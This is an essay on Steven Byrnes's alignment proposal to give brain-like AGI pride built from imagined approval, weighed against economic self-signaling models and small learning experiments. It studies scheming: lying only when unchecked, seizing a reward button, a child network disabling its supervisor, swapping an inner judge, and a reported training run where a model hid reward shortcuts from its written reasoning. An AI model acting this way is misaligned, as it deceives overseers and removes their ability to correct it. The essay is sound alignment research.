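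*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) supposes that somebody has worked out how to build a brain-like AGI and asks what the programmers should make it want. Compassion alone would be risky, because a powerful machine that cared only about how people feel might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Byrnes thinks compassion doesn't lead humans to do this because they also take pride in being honest, respecting others' wishes and following shared norms. He proposes understanding where that pride comes from and adapting it for a machine, without copying human nature wholesale.

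### Rewards for acts and rewards for thoughts

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a number after each attempt, and gradually does more of whatever led to high numbers. The reward function is the part of the code that produces the number. Byrnes believes that the brain also has a reward function, which gives low scores to pain and high scores to eating when hungry. Eating cheese sets off reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward in this sense.

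*Social drives 1* (2025) describes a desire as something the brain learns from these signals. Whatever a person had in mind just before a reward comes to seem good in itself, but only as long as it keeps predicting reward. She judges a plan by her current desires, so if she has never smoked, she can refuse a cigarette because she doesn't want to become addicted, even though smoking might well produce reward.

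Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Examples include points for winning a game and the scores that a chatbot's answers earn during training. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. Some programs already have one, such as a bonus for curiosity. Byrnes expects curiosity to make a machine harder to align, so a reward that depends on thoughts is not necessarily safe.

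### Why punishing lies teaches concealment

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. In a hypothetical example, an AGI gains 1 from each lie, perhaps because lying saves it work, and loses 10 if its programmers, who can check 60 percent of its answers, catch the lie.

| What the AGI does | Average reward per answer |
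|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0 |
| Always lies | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (1 − 10) = −5 |
| Lies only when nobody can check | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

Honesty is the AGI's best strategy until it can tell which answers its programmers can check, after which it does better by lying only about the answers they cannot check. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 does not change this, because an AGI that lies selectively is never penalized. Better checking reduces the gain from selective lying but removes it only if the programmers catch every lie.

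The same reasoning applies to rewards for good behavior. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes predicts that the robot will develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them. If it could see the button, it would come to want the button pressed, and might eventually seize it.

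Setting traps, such as fake chances to misbehave, and punishing the AGI whenever it takes one might not prevent this, because the AGI may only learn which misbehavior gets caught. Byrnes compares it to a prisoner whose guards have caught and punished him several times for trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards dead, he will leave, because his failures taught him which escapes don't work but he still wants to be free. A learning program also might not settle on "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody can tell". Programs already learn exceptions like this when doing so earns more reward, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue.

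A machine trained this way would behave much like a person in the economists' models who cares about social image but not self-image. It would lose this motive for prosocial behavior when no one could see its actions.

### From a friend's smile to pride

Byrnes's alternative starts from a hypothesized part of the human reward function that responds to other people's feelings. *Social drives 1* sorts the effects of this part by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

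| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when my friend is happy | Approval Reward: it feels good when my friend is pleased with me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when my enemy suffers | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight |

For an AGI, Byrnes would leave out the two rewards that concern enemies. Approval Reward is the source of pride, in five steps.

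Pride begins in interactions with other people. Suppose a woman is talking to Zoe, whom she admires. The woman gets a positive reward signal if Zoe seems pleased with her and a negative one if Zoe seems annoyed. The signal is stronger the more important Zoe seems to her. She comes to want Zoe to like her and what she does.

Next, the reward spreads from what she sees to what she thinks. If she realizes an hour later that a puzzling remark of Zoe's was a compliment, she feels pleased at that moment, although nothing around her has changed. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why evolution might have built brains this way. Genes can equip a brain to react to the sight of a large spider, but not directly to the knowledge that one is hiding nearby. If the sight alone produced a negative reward, she could stop it by closing her eyes. She stays uneasy with her eyes closed because the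 reward function itself has learned to respond to thoughts that resemble seeing a spider.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) suggests that people keep such reactions even when nothing follows from them because the brain adjusts its detector for other people only when real people are present. The detector goes on responding to thoughts about people who are absent. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea in exchange for vaporizing a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AGI with a behaviorist reward function would feel no such displeasure. The example concerns compassion, but Byrnes proposes the same mechanism for approval.

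Imagining approval feels good, so people learn to do it often. The feeling is much weaker than the one from praise by someone who is present, but it is available at any time. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes calls this habit an almost universal addiction and would not be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

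Pride is what the habit of imagining other people's approval feels like. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when he puts on a pair, because at the back of his mind he pictures their reaction. On Byrnes's account, someone who gives up small pleasures to save for a car benefits now as well as later, because she already enjoys the thought of what her friends would say about her discipline.

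Approval Reward also makes people want to impress a friend tomorrow, which they can do by planning and, if necessary, by deceiving the friend. Pride, by contrast, depends on what a person is doing and thinking now, and Byrnes argues that it therefore does not directly lead to scheming about the future.

The last step connects pride to self-image, which determines which desires a person endorses. A person may want candy and wish she didn't, or dislike homework and wish she liked it. An AGI without Approval Reward would have little reason for such conflicts. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep wanting that, since losing the desire would make a cure less likely. Byrnes argues that for a person, the thought of having a desire brings its own reward or penalty, which depends mostly on whether the people she admires would be impressed by the desire. Those people cannot read her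 mind, but her reward function responds to her thoughts. She regards the desires that would impress them as truly hers, and the others as urges.

This would also explain why people often welcome changes in their goals. If a person's friends admire those who grow wiser with age, she can take pride in giving up an earlier ambition. An AGI that wanted only to achieve that ambition would resist giving it up.

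### Observation and conjecture

Parts of this account are familiar from everyday life. People enjoy praise, feel proud or ashamed when they are alone, and disown some of their wishes. The claim that pride consists of imagined approval is an interpretation of these experiences, and Byrnes supports it mainly with examples and introspection. The figure of 10,000 moments a day is a guess.

The brain mechanism is more speculative. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarizes Byrnes's picture of the brain as two systems. One learns from experience, and the other, mostly hardwired, sets goals and sends the reward signals that guide the learning. Approval Reward would belong to the second system. Byrnes attributes it to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which, as far as he knows, nobody has identified. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues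 that almost nobody who combines neuroscience with AI studies the brain's reward function.

Some of Byrnes's colleagues favor a simpler theory, that people are always seeking status and hide this from themselves. Byrnes accepts that people seek status but denies that this explains pride. Some people stand by a principle even when they are confident that the people they care about most will despise them for it, which is hard to explain as a search for those people's good opinion. But such cases don't show that imagined approval is the motive, since a person might instead be following a rule for its own sake. That explanation is also hard to rule out in experiments on private honesty.

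The proposal requires only that a few people sometimes act from pride, not that most do. That would show that a brain can work this way, and engineers designing a machine could try to learn how. Byrnes compares this to the Wright brothers, who studied soaring birds and then built something that did not look like a bird.

Programmers would have to add Approval Reward deliberately. Byrnes sees no reason for it to appear by itself in a machine that learns by reinforcement, and says that nobody yet knows how to code it. Language models are a partial exception, because they show some of the same behavior by imitating people who have it.

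### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes's main example of pride restraining someone appears in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires at least one person who thinks honesty is important. Byrnes calls this person Hugh. A few words of praise from Hugh could change Alex's life.

Suppose Alex sees a way to trick Hugh into thinking that he is more honest than he is, and is sure it would work. His decision goes as follows:

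1. Alex thinks of the plan and pictures its result, in which Hugh, completely deceived, admires him. This part is attractive.
2. He also pictures what Hugh would think if he could see the plan now. Hugh has not been deceived yet and would be appalled.
3. That imagined reaction produces a bad feeling immediately, while Alex is still deciding.
4. The plan now seems bad to him, so he drops it.

If Alex only wanted to maximize Hugh's approval, he would go ahead with the trick, because it would succeed. He refuses because the Hugh he imagines judges the plan before the trick can change the real Hugh's opinion.

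The bad feeling may not be enough to stop Alex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prospect of Hugh's admiration is worth 10 to him and imagining Hugh's disgust is worth −15. The trick is then worth −5, and he rejects it. If Hugh's admiration would also get him a job worth 8, the total rises to 3, and he goes through with it. Byrnes claims only that the imagined reaction counts against the plan, and accepts that other considerations can outweigh it.

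What Alex believes about Hugh matters more than what Hugh is actually like. If Hugh secretly lies all the time, this does not affect Alex's pride in honesty until Alex finds out. The judge could even be Jesus or a cartoon character. Alex cannot deceive a cartoon character into admiring him, so his wish to live up to its standards cannot turn into a plan to manipulate it.

### Letting the present judge decide

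Byrnes uses Alex to revive an idea from AI alignment. In the 2010s, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", AI systems that would do only what their human supervisors would want. Such a system would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to.

In 2018 another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, showed how this idea resembles the solution to a simpler problem. If an agent tries to maximize the output of its own utility function, the code that scores outcomes, it can cheat by rewriting the function. It has no reason to do so if it instead scores each plan with its current function. A plan to rewrite the function usually scores badly, because it does nothing to bring about the outcomes that the current function scores highly. Demski pointed out that the same change could help when the score comes from a person.

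| What the agent tries to raise | How it can cheat | What should judge its plans instead | Byrnes's human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output of its utility function | Rewrite the function | The function as it is now | Refusing to have one's brain wired for constant pleasure |
| A person's rating | Deceive or brainwash the person | The person as he or she is now | Alex refusing to trick Hugh |

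In the second case, the supervisor would reject a plan to brainwash her if she could consider it beforehand, even though she would praise the results afterwards. Alex's imagined Hugh has the supervisor's role. For an AGI, a human supervisor might take Hugh's place, and honesty might stand for a wider set of virtues, including loyalty, obedience and integrity.

Demski also described two difficulties. First, a real supervisor could not inspect the plans. Even one person considers millions of plans a year in daily life, and an AGI's plans would be in terms that nobody else understood. The AGI would therefore need a learned imitation of the supervisor, which might come to differ from the original. Second, the supervisor may not know enough. If an AGI inventing new materials is deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, an accurate imitation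 of the supervisor would have no answer.

Christiano's program included methods for dealing with these difficulties, called iterated distillation and amplification, but Byrnes has never believed that they would work well. He thinks the human example adds evidence that a capable mind can contain an imagined judge and still function. He says he does not know whether it also suggests a way around Demski's difficulties or a safe way to build an AGI.

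### Two inner audiences

Alex and the economists' self-signaler both behave well for an audience in their own heads, but the two audiences work differently. Neither Byrnes nor the economists make the comparison below.

Prelec and Bodner's self-signaler maximizes u(a, v) + λ·E[W(v) | a], where the second term is the value of what the act tells her about her type. Byrnes describes his agent in words, but in similar notation Alex would maximize something like

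U = u(a) + κ·J(a, reasons for a)

Here J is the reaction of the judge Alex imagines, and κ is how much he admires that judge. The formula does not depend on what Alex believes about his own type.

| | Economists' self-signaler | Byrnes's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The person herself, as an observer of her own acts | Someone she admires, as she imagines them |
| What the judge considers | The act, because her motives are hidden or soon forgotten | The plan and the motives behind it |
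| What produces the good feeling | Evidence that she is a good type | The thought of the judge's approval |
| What weakens the motive | Being sure of her type already, or having another explanation for the act | Ceasing to admire the judge, or imagining a judge who doesn't care |

The woman who remembered three gifts was already 98.5 percent sure that she was generous, so she could learn little about herself from a fourth. If she were like Alex, the fourth gift could please her as much as the first, because the person she admires would still approve. A man who is certain that he is a liar likewise gains nothing, as a self-signaler, from one honest answer, but he might still be ashamed to lie while picturing Hugh.

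Byrnes's agent also cares less than a self-signaler about how many other people do the deed. Alex can be proud of ordinary honesty as long as Hugh values it. But if Hugh admired only rare virtues, the number of people who share them would matter again.

Payment has a similar effect in both accounts, but for different reasons. A self-signaler who accepts pay for a good deed can no longer be sure why she did it. Byrnes's agent may know exactly why she did it and still feel less proud, but only if the judge she imagines looks down on people who do good for money.

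Bovens objects that good news about a trait is no reason to act if the act cannot change the trait. This objection has less force in Alex's case, because he does not need his honesty to prove anything about a fixed character. The thought of Hugh's approval feels good, and that feeling helps motivate him. In this respect the imagined Hugh is closer to Adam Smith's inner spectator, although Smith's spectator is impartial and Hugh is just someone Alex admires.

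The two accounts often predict the same behavior. A self-signaling Alex would also hesitate to trick Hugh, because he would learn from doing so that he is dishonest. Both accounts can also explain why people refuse even to consider selling a family grave. A self-signaler would take her curiosity about the price as evidence of her character, while Byrnes's agent would imagine a judge disapproving of the thought.

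An experiment could separate the two motives by changing what people believe about someone they admire. Participants might learn that a scientist they admire thinks small lies are harmless, and then report die rolls that only they can see. Lying would reveal as much about the participants as before, so self-signalers whose own standards had not changed should lie no more often, while participants like Alex should lie more.

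## Whether self-approval would restrain an AGI that no one can watch

Suppose programmers give a brain-like AGI something like Byrnes's Approval Reward and then set it to work that nobody can check. To rely on its pride, they would need five things to be true:

1. Pride works when nobody is watching.
2. The judge that the AGI imagines approves of being honest, not just of seeming honest.
3. The AGI cannot exchange that judge for a more lenient one.
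4. Pride outweighs anything the AGI could gain by misbehaving.
5. All of this remains true as the AGI learns more and gains power.

Byrnes doesn't claim that all five premises hold. Replying to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he wrote that he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, though he knows of no proof that it can't. Even if each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be only about 33%.

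### Honesty without an observer

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether honesty depends on a slim chance of getting caught. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this as a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and optimist. The pessimist argues that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI could find plans for which getting caught would be outrageously implausible, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another.

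The optimist replies that fear of getting caught doesn't match what Byrnes feels. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even if he knows it will annoy them. Someone who mainly feared disapproval would worry more about the disagreement than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is afraid of failing to be honest and correct, especially in public but also in private.

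The pessimist then suggests that pride needs occasional contact with real approval, since people start behaving strangely or badly in isolation or when they have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Perhaps the need for real approval depends on a setting in the brain that programmers could change. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

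This evidence is thin because it comes mostly from the introspection of one man who describes himself as unusually scrupulous, and because Lee always had colleagues and voters who could see much of what he did. Experiments on private lying give the optimist some support, since they show that something internal restrains people, but nobody has shown that it is pride.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a small program whose motivation persists after its observer leaves. The program learns to move around a five-by-five grid with obstacles. A simulated caregiver rewards it with 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and each step forward subtracts 0.045. A four-step trip to the square therefore yields about 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. The same trip then yields −0.18, and an ordinary learning program soon stops reaching the square.

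A second version of the program had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while she was present. After she left, the predictions replaced them:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

- Rₑ is the cost of moving.
- Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the internal prediction of it.
- P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after she leaves.

Averaged over ten runs, this program kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it also kept learning alone on grids with five. There it did better than a program that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as one that still received her real rewards. In another task, the caregiver rewarded the program only when a second player reached a goal, and the program had to move a boulder out of that player's way. It kept helping after she left.

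An internal judge can therefore replace an absent one, at least in a simple world. But the caregiver saw everything the program did during training, so it could never learn that fooling her was easier than pleasing her. After training, the only thing it could gain by misbehaving was a small saving on movement.

A later experiment, in Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), gave the program a stronger temptation. Balogh starts from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should have "maternal instincts", and argues that a machine must first learn to care, as a child does. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network how acceptable each action is for the person it affects. The child can then bring water to thirsty people or do a task of its own that may earn it a larger reward. The child kept what it had learned after the mother left, and applied it without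 new training when the number of people rose from two to 128. But the child's judgment works as a veto that rules out harmful actions whenever an acceptable one is available. The experiment therefore shows that a learned standard can persist, but not that a wish to live up to the standard would be enough to restrain a machine.

### Being honest or seeming honest

An AGI might be proud of the wrong thing. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a man named Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, his friends or favorite celebrities admire people who know about wine. Bob enjoys their approval, learns to imagine it when they aren't around, and becomes proud of what he knows.

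In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. When he hears someone talk about it with enthusiasm, his excitement about wine turns into admiration for the speaker. He then becomes proud of knowing about wine because the speaker would approve of it.

With the person-first route, programmers could choose whose approval the AGI wants, for instance by using software that recognizes one person on video, but not which of that person's preferences the AGI would learn to satisfy. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn "coming across as honest" before it learns honesty.

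Suppose Hugh, the honest man whom Alex admires, reads 100 answers from an AGI. Eighty are honest and look honest, ten are honest but look evasive, and ten are false but look honest. He approves of the 90 that look honest. The rule "Hugh approves of answers that look honest" correctly predicts all 100 of his reactions, while "Hugh approves of honest answers" predicts only 80. A program that learns from his reactions will therefore tend to learn the first rule.

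Programmers could try to freeze the AGI's desires early, while it still earns approval by honest means. Byrnes doubts such a period would exist, because people react from the start to how the AGI comes across.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. The AGI would begin with an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It would come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes explains his own honesty this way. He calls such a system a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", and it would tell people its conclusions about the dangers of advanced AI whether or not they wanted to hear them. He expects this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

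A love of understanding does not by itself make anyone honest, since a spy may love finding things out and tell nobody. The plan requires the AGI's pleasure in a subject to extend to sharing it with others. Byrnes once thought people do this because they falsely assume others have the same interests, but a capable AGI would soon correct that mistake. He now suspects that it comes from some "cross-talk" between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people, which would not depend on a false belief. He is still unsure how this works, so an essential part of the plan is missing.

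The pessimist calls this a "Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it would stay stable once the AGI became powerful and could modify itself. The optimist answers that the plan may look convoluted only because nobody has found a simple way to describe it. That possibility justifies more research, but not relying on the plan.

Byrnes would also have the AGI want some ordinary approval from real people. It needs to share its insights with them, and wanting their approval may encourage respect for fairness. But this also brings back some of the pressure to seem honest, so the result depends on a balance that nobody yet knows how to set.

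### Keeping the same judge

Someone who imagines a judge may be able to replace that judge with another. One reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, who had been "pathologically selfless", reported doing this on purpose. They replaced the vague person whose approval they used to imagine with a type of fictional character they chose. They then began to feel proud of acts that benefited themselves, which had almost never happened before. They also lost some other feelings, and the deaths of loved ones have barely affected them since. They described the result as a mess but not a failure.

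This is one anonymous person's unverified account of their own mind. But Byrnes needs only a few examples of people acting from pride to show that a brain can work that way. By the same standard, one person who has replaced their judge shows that a brain can do that too. An AGI that could edit its own code might be able to replace its judge more easily.

One possible reply is that the current judge must first approve of the replacement. Alex won't trick Hugh because the Hugh he imagines would be appalled by the plan, and an AGI might refuse to replace its judge for the same reason. This safeguard works better against one large change than against many small ones. If each judge accepted a successor who was 5 percent less strict (an invented figure), less than half of the original strictness would remain after 14 replacements. Byrnes describes a loop in which people's desires affect whom they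 admire, and those they admire affect their desires, but he expects this loop to hold desires somewhat in place.

An AGI might also still want its own approval but stop caring about people. Byrnes observes that people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to feel for someone or shut them out, based partly on which feels better. An AGI that made the same kind of decision could become as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. It could also avoid learning whom its actions hurt, as people do in experiments on willful ignorance, and then it would have no reason to disapprove of itself.

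In a comment on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Wei Dai asked a broader question: what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good? A cartoon character can't object when its admirer misjudges what it would want, and the real Hugh could object only to things he finds out about. Wei Dai also couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy, where mistakes are hard to detect, who works mainly for the imagined approval of a fictional or historical figure. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for aligning AGI, which leaves the question open.

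Balogh's experiment suggests a partial answer, which is to let the judge learn only from what happens to the people affected. The child scores each action from 0 to 1, and the veto blocks anything below 0.5 if a better action is available. Failing to bring water in time scores 0.2, and giving someone poisoned water scores 0. Suppose a second teacher insists that everything is fine and has a share f of the influence on these scores. An action that deserves a score of s then ends up with

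(1 − f)·s + f

Failing to bring water becomes acceptable once f reaches 0.375, and poisoning someone becomes acceptable once it reaches 0.5. In another test, Balogh gave the mother a rule with a gap. A child whose scores also depended on its own reward exploited the gap in four out of five runs, while a child that learned only from what happened to people repaired it.

This kind of correction requires reliable information about how people are faring. That information is easy to get when the question is whether water is clean or poisoned. If an AGI gives advice about war or economic policy, the harm might take years to appear, and people might never trace it back to the advice.

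### When the prize is too large

The economic models imply a limit on how much self-image can restrain anyone. The economists do not apply their models to machines, so extending this limit to an AGI is an inference from their equations. In the simplest case of Prelec and Bodner's model of self-signaling, a person's self-image adds λ times her estimate of her own type to her utility.

1. Whatever she does, her estimate lies somewhere between the worst possible type and the best.
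2. Choosing one act over another can therefore change her estimate by at most the difference between these two types.
3. So the most that one choice can gain her in self-image is

   λ × (best type − worst type)

4. If a misdeed is worth more to her than this, she will commit it, whatever it tells her about herself.

Suppose an AGI's altruism could be anything from 0 to 1 and λ, the weight it puts on self-image, is 10. It can lose at most 10 in self-image from a misdeed, so it will commit any misdeed that gains it 11. The restraint is usually weaker. If AGIs of every type were honest, an honest AGI would estimate its own altruism at the average, 0.5, and a misdeed that proved it to be the worst type would lower its self-image by only 5. Models in which types follow a bell curve have no such limit, but only because they allow altruism to be arbitrarily high or low.

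Programmers could choose a larger λ, but this would also increase the waste that self-signaling causes. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who care a great deal about an identity keep trying to prove it to themselves even when their actions no longer provide evidence of it. An AGI with a very large λ might likewise spend its time on displays of virtue, or refuse useful work because accepting it could lower its opinion of its own character.

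Balogh proves a similar result for any fixed penalty. In the water world, the child receives thanks worth 3 for helping and a penalty of c for neglecting someone. It prefers its own task as soon as that task is worth more than 3 + c. A higher penalty only raises this threshold, which is 1,003 for a penalty of 1,000. A fixed penalty is always enough only if there is a limit to how much the child can value anything. If its values always lie between −M and M, the penalty must be greater than 2M.

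Self-image acts like a penalty of at most λ × (best type − worst type). Because this penalty has a maximum, it could restrain an AGI that can gain only a limited amount from any outcome, but not one whose possible gains have no upper limit.

A veto avoids this problem because it rules out harmful actions before the child compares rewards, so no reward can lead the child to choose them. The closest human equivalent is probably a taboo. But a veto blocks only the harmful actions on its list, and it replaces self-approval as a motive instead of strengthening it.

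A self-signaler that is certain of its type also has nothing to signal, and an AGI might come close to certainty by keeping a complete record of its actions or inspecting its own code. The better its record, the less its next misdeed would lower its self-image. If the woman who remembered three gifts had remembered ten, a refusal would lower the probability that she is generous by only about 3 in a million. For an AGI with the same record and a λ of 10, the loss from a refusal would be 0.00003.

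Pride in Byrnes's sense avoids this second problem, because Alex can picture Hugh's disgust without learning anything new about himself. An AGI with this kind of pride could therefore find the thought of its thousandth lie as unpleasant as the thought of its first.

The limit on size still applies, unless the imagined disgust grows with the prize. Hugh would presumably be more appalled by a seizure of power than by a small lie, so the disgust might grow somewhat. But a large prize does not always come with an obvious harm, and there may be a limit to how bad a thought can feel.

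In a second dialogue, Byrnes considers whether pride would lose to an AGI's other goals. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and also takes pride in following social norms. It could gradually shift those norms, without ever breaking one, until they allowed it to drug everyone into bliss. The optimist replies that pride need not be shortsighted, and that an AGI that cared about what sort of force it was in the world would notice this pattern and dislike it.

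The optimist also argues that a suitable balance must exist. An extremely strong wish for people's pleasure would override everything else, and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without overriding the rest. Byrnes concludes that the problem can be solved in principle, but he admits that nobody knows the right strength.

The pessimist points out that this argument could fail, because the wish might take over as soon as it was strong enough to matter. A balance that works for small decisions may also fail for large ones. In the earlier example, imagining Hugh's disgust was worth −15 to Alex, enough to stop him from playing a trick worth 10 but not one worth 18. An AGI that could take control of a country would face a far larger temptation than any its programmers could safely use to test the balance.

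### Learning and power

As an AGI learns, it will meet situations that its programmers never considered. Suppose people label some of its actions as honest and others as dishonest, and it learns from these labels to like or dislike its own plans. When it meets new situations, its programmers must decide whether to let these reactions keep changing. Byrnes calls this problem "the visceral reaction updating dilemma".

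If human supervisors supply the labels that train an AGI's inner judge, the labels will eventually be wrong. For example, an AGI might design financial products too complicated for anyone else to understand. If its supervisors label a misleading summary as honest because it is clear and well written, the inner judge learns to approve of misleading summaries. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it.

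If developers freeze the judge's reactions, the AGI will eventually understand things those reactions don't account for. Suppose the judge has learned that dishonesty means telling people false things. The AGI later discovers that it can lead people to almost any conclusion by choosing which true facts to show them. The frozen judge doesn't react, because nothing it learned covers this case.

Byrnes describes a similar dilemma over whether programmers should lock in a value such as "torture is wrong". If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want after its ideas change. If they do, they rule out moral progress and create a system that may break when the world changes.

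He finds both options in each dilemma hard to accept, but notes that humanity would face the same choices even if AGI were impossible. He leans toward letting reactions and values change, because people already live this way, and hopes the AGI would use its foresight to protect the values it cares about. His truth-seeking AGI would postpone part of the problem by giving advice before anyone built radical new technology. But he thinks philosophical reasoning alone could change the AGI's ideas enough to cause trouble.

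If the AGI's reactions keep changing in response to labels, people have to supply those labels. Its pride would then depend on their regular correction, which it could influence once it was powerful enough to influence them. This makes it harder to argue that pride works without an observer. The pessimist likewise suggests that this dilemma is why people need occasional real approval.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner show what can happen when an imperfect judge stays fixed. They trained the internal judge on only a twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver. The program's internal reward rose, but it reached the green square less often, because it had learned to go around in loops that the judge mistakenly rewarded. In their main experiment, doubling the feedback reduced the judge's error about tenfold. But those tests used new grids that closely resembled the old ones, and an AGI may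 face situations unlike any it has seen before.

Balogh tried a compromise between updating and freezing. The child could keep learning, and even change its internal representation of the world, but the system accepted a change only if the child could still make all its earlier judgments correctly and by a safe margin. In a test where the child prepared replies to people, it completed 270 conversations without a harmful word. The method needs a complete list of the judgments to preserve, which is possible in a world with 27 kinds of situation and action, but nobody could write one for an AGI.

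A powerful AGI may also be able to remove its supervisor. Balogh let the child switch off the mother, who had been ending its turn, and so its rewards, whenever it tried to do something harmful. The child switched her off if the thanks it received for helping were worth less than about 82 percent of the reward for its own task. It was still following its rules about the people who needed water, but those rules didn't cover the mother. An AGI that was proud of never lying to Hugh might likewise see nothing wrong with locking him out of the control room. Programmers would have to make it proud of accepting supervision too.

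### Evidence from current language models

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the closest systems researchers can test are large language models. Any apparent pride in them comes mainly from imitating people, whereas in a brain-like AGI it would have to come from the reward function. Optimists find language models' behavior reassuring, while pessimists expect it to break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't take a side.

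Language models seem to act differently when they interact with others. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, used Google's Gemma-3-27B to simulate 50 residents of Los Angeles over five days. In one version, the agents went on a first date each day and could see and discuss some of what their dates had done. In the other, they faced the same choices alone.

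| Choice | Alone | With a social life |
|---|---|---|
| Share a video expressing moral outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Make a large public donation | 26% | 35% |

This may be imitation rather than an image motive, because the agents with a social life also saw what others had shared or given. Cross and colleagues explain the results mainly by imitation. Researchers could isolate the effect of an audience by letting every agent see what others did but hiding some agents' choices from the rest. The agents that shared outrage while alone are not evidence of self-image either, since a model trained on human text would sometimes do this out of something like habit.

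A training run at Google offers more direct evidence about the difference between being good and seeming good. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check how they reached the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a run in which training put direct pressure on this written reasoning. It looks at how that pressure affected the model's use of shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without properly doing the task.

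During training, the model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

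The result matters for Byrnes's proposal because Approval Reward also responds to thoughts. A model can change its written reasoning without changing what it does. Approval Reward would respond to the AGI's plans themselves, which should be harder to disguise. But the part of the reward function that recognizes shameful plans would have to be learned, and it could miss some. Punishing an AGI for picturing Hugh's disgust might then teach it to carry out the plan without thinking of Hugh. Researchers could test for this by rewarding a small learning program for forbidden plans and checking whether it gave up the plans or only the thoughts its judge could recognize.
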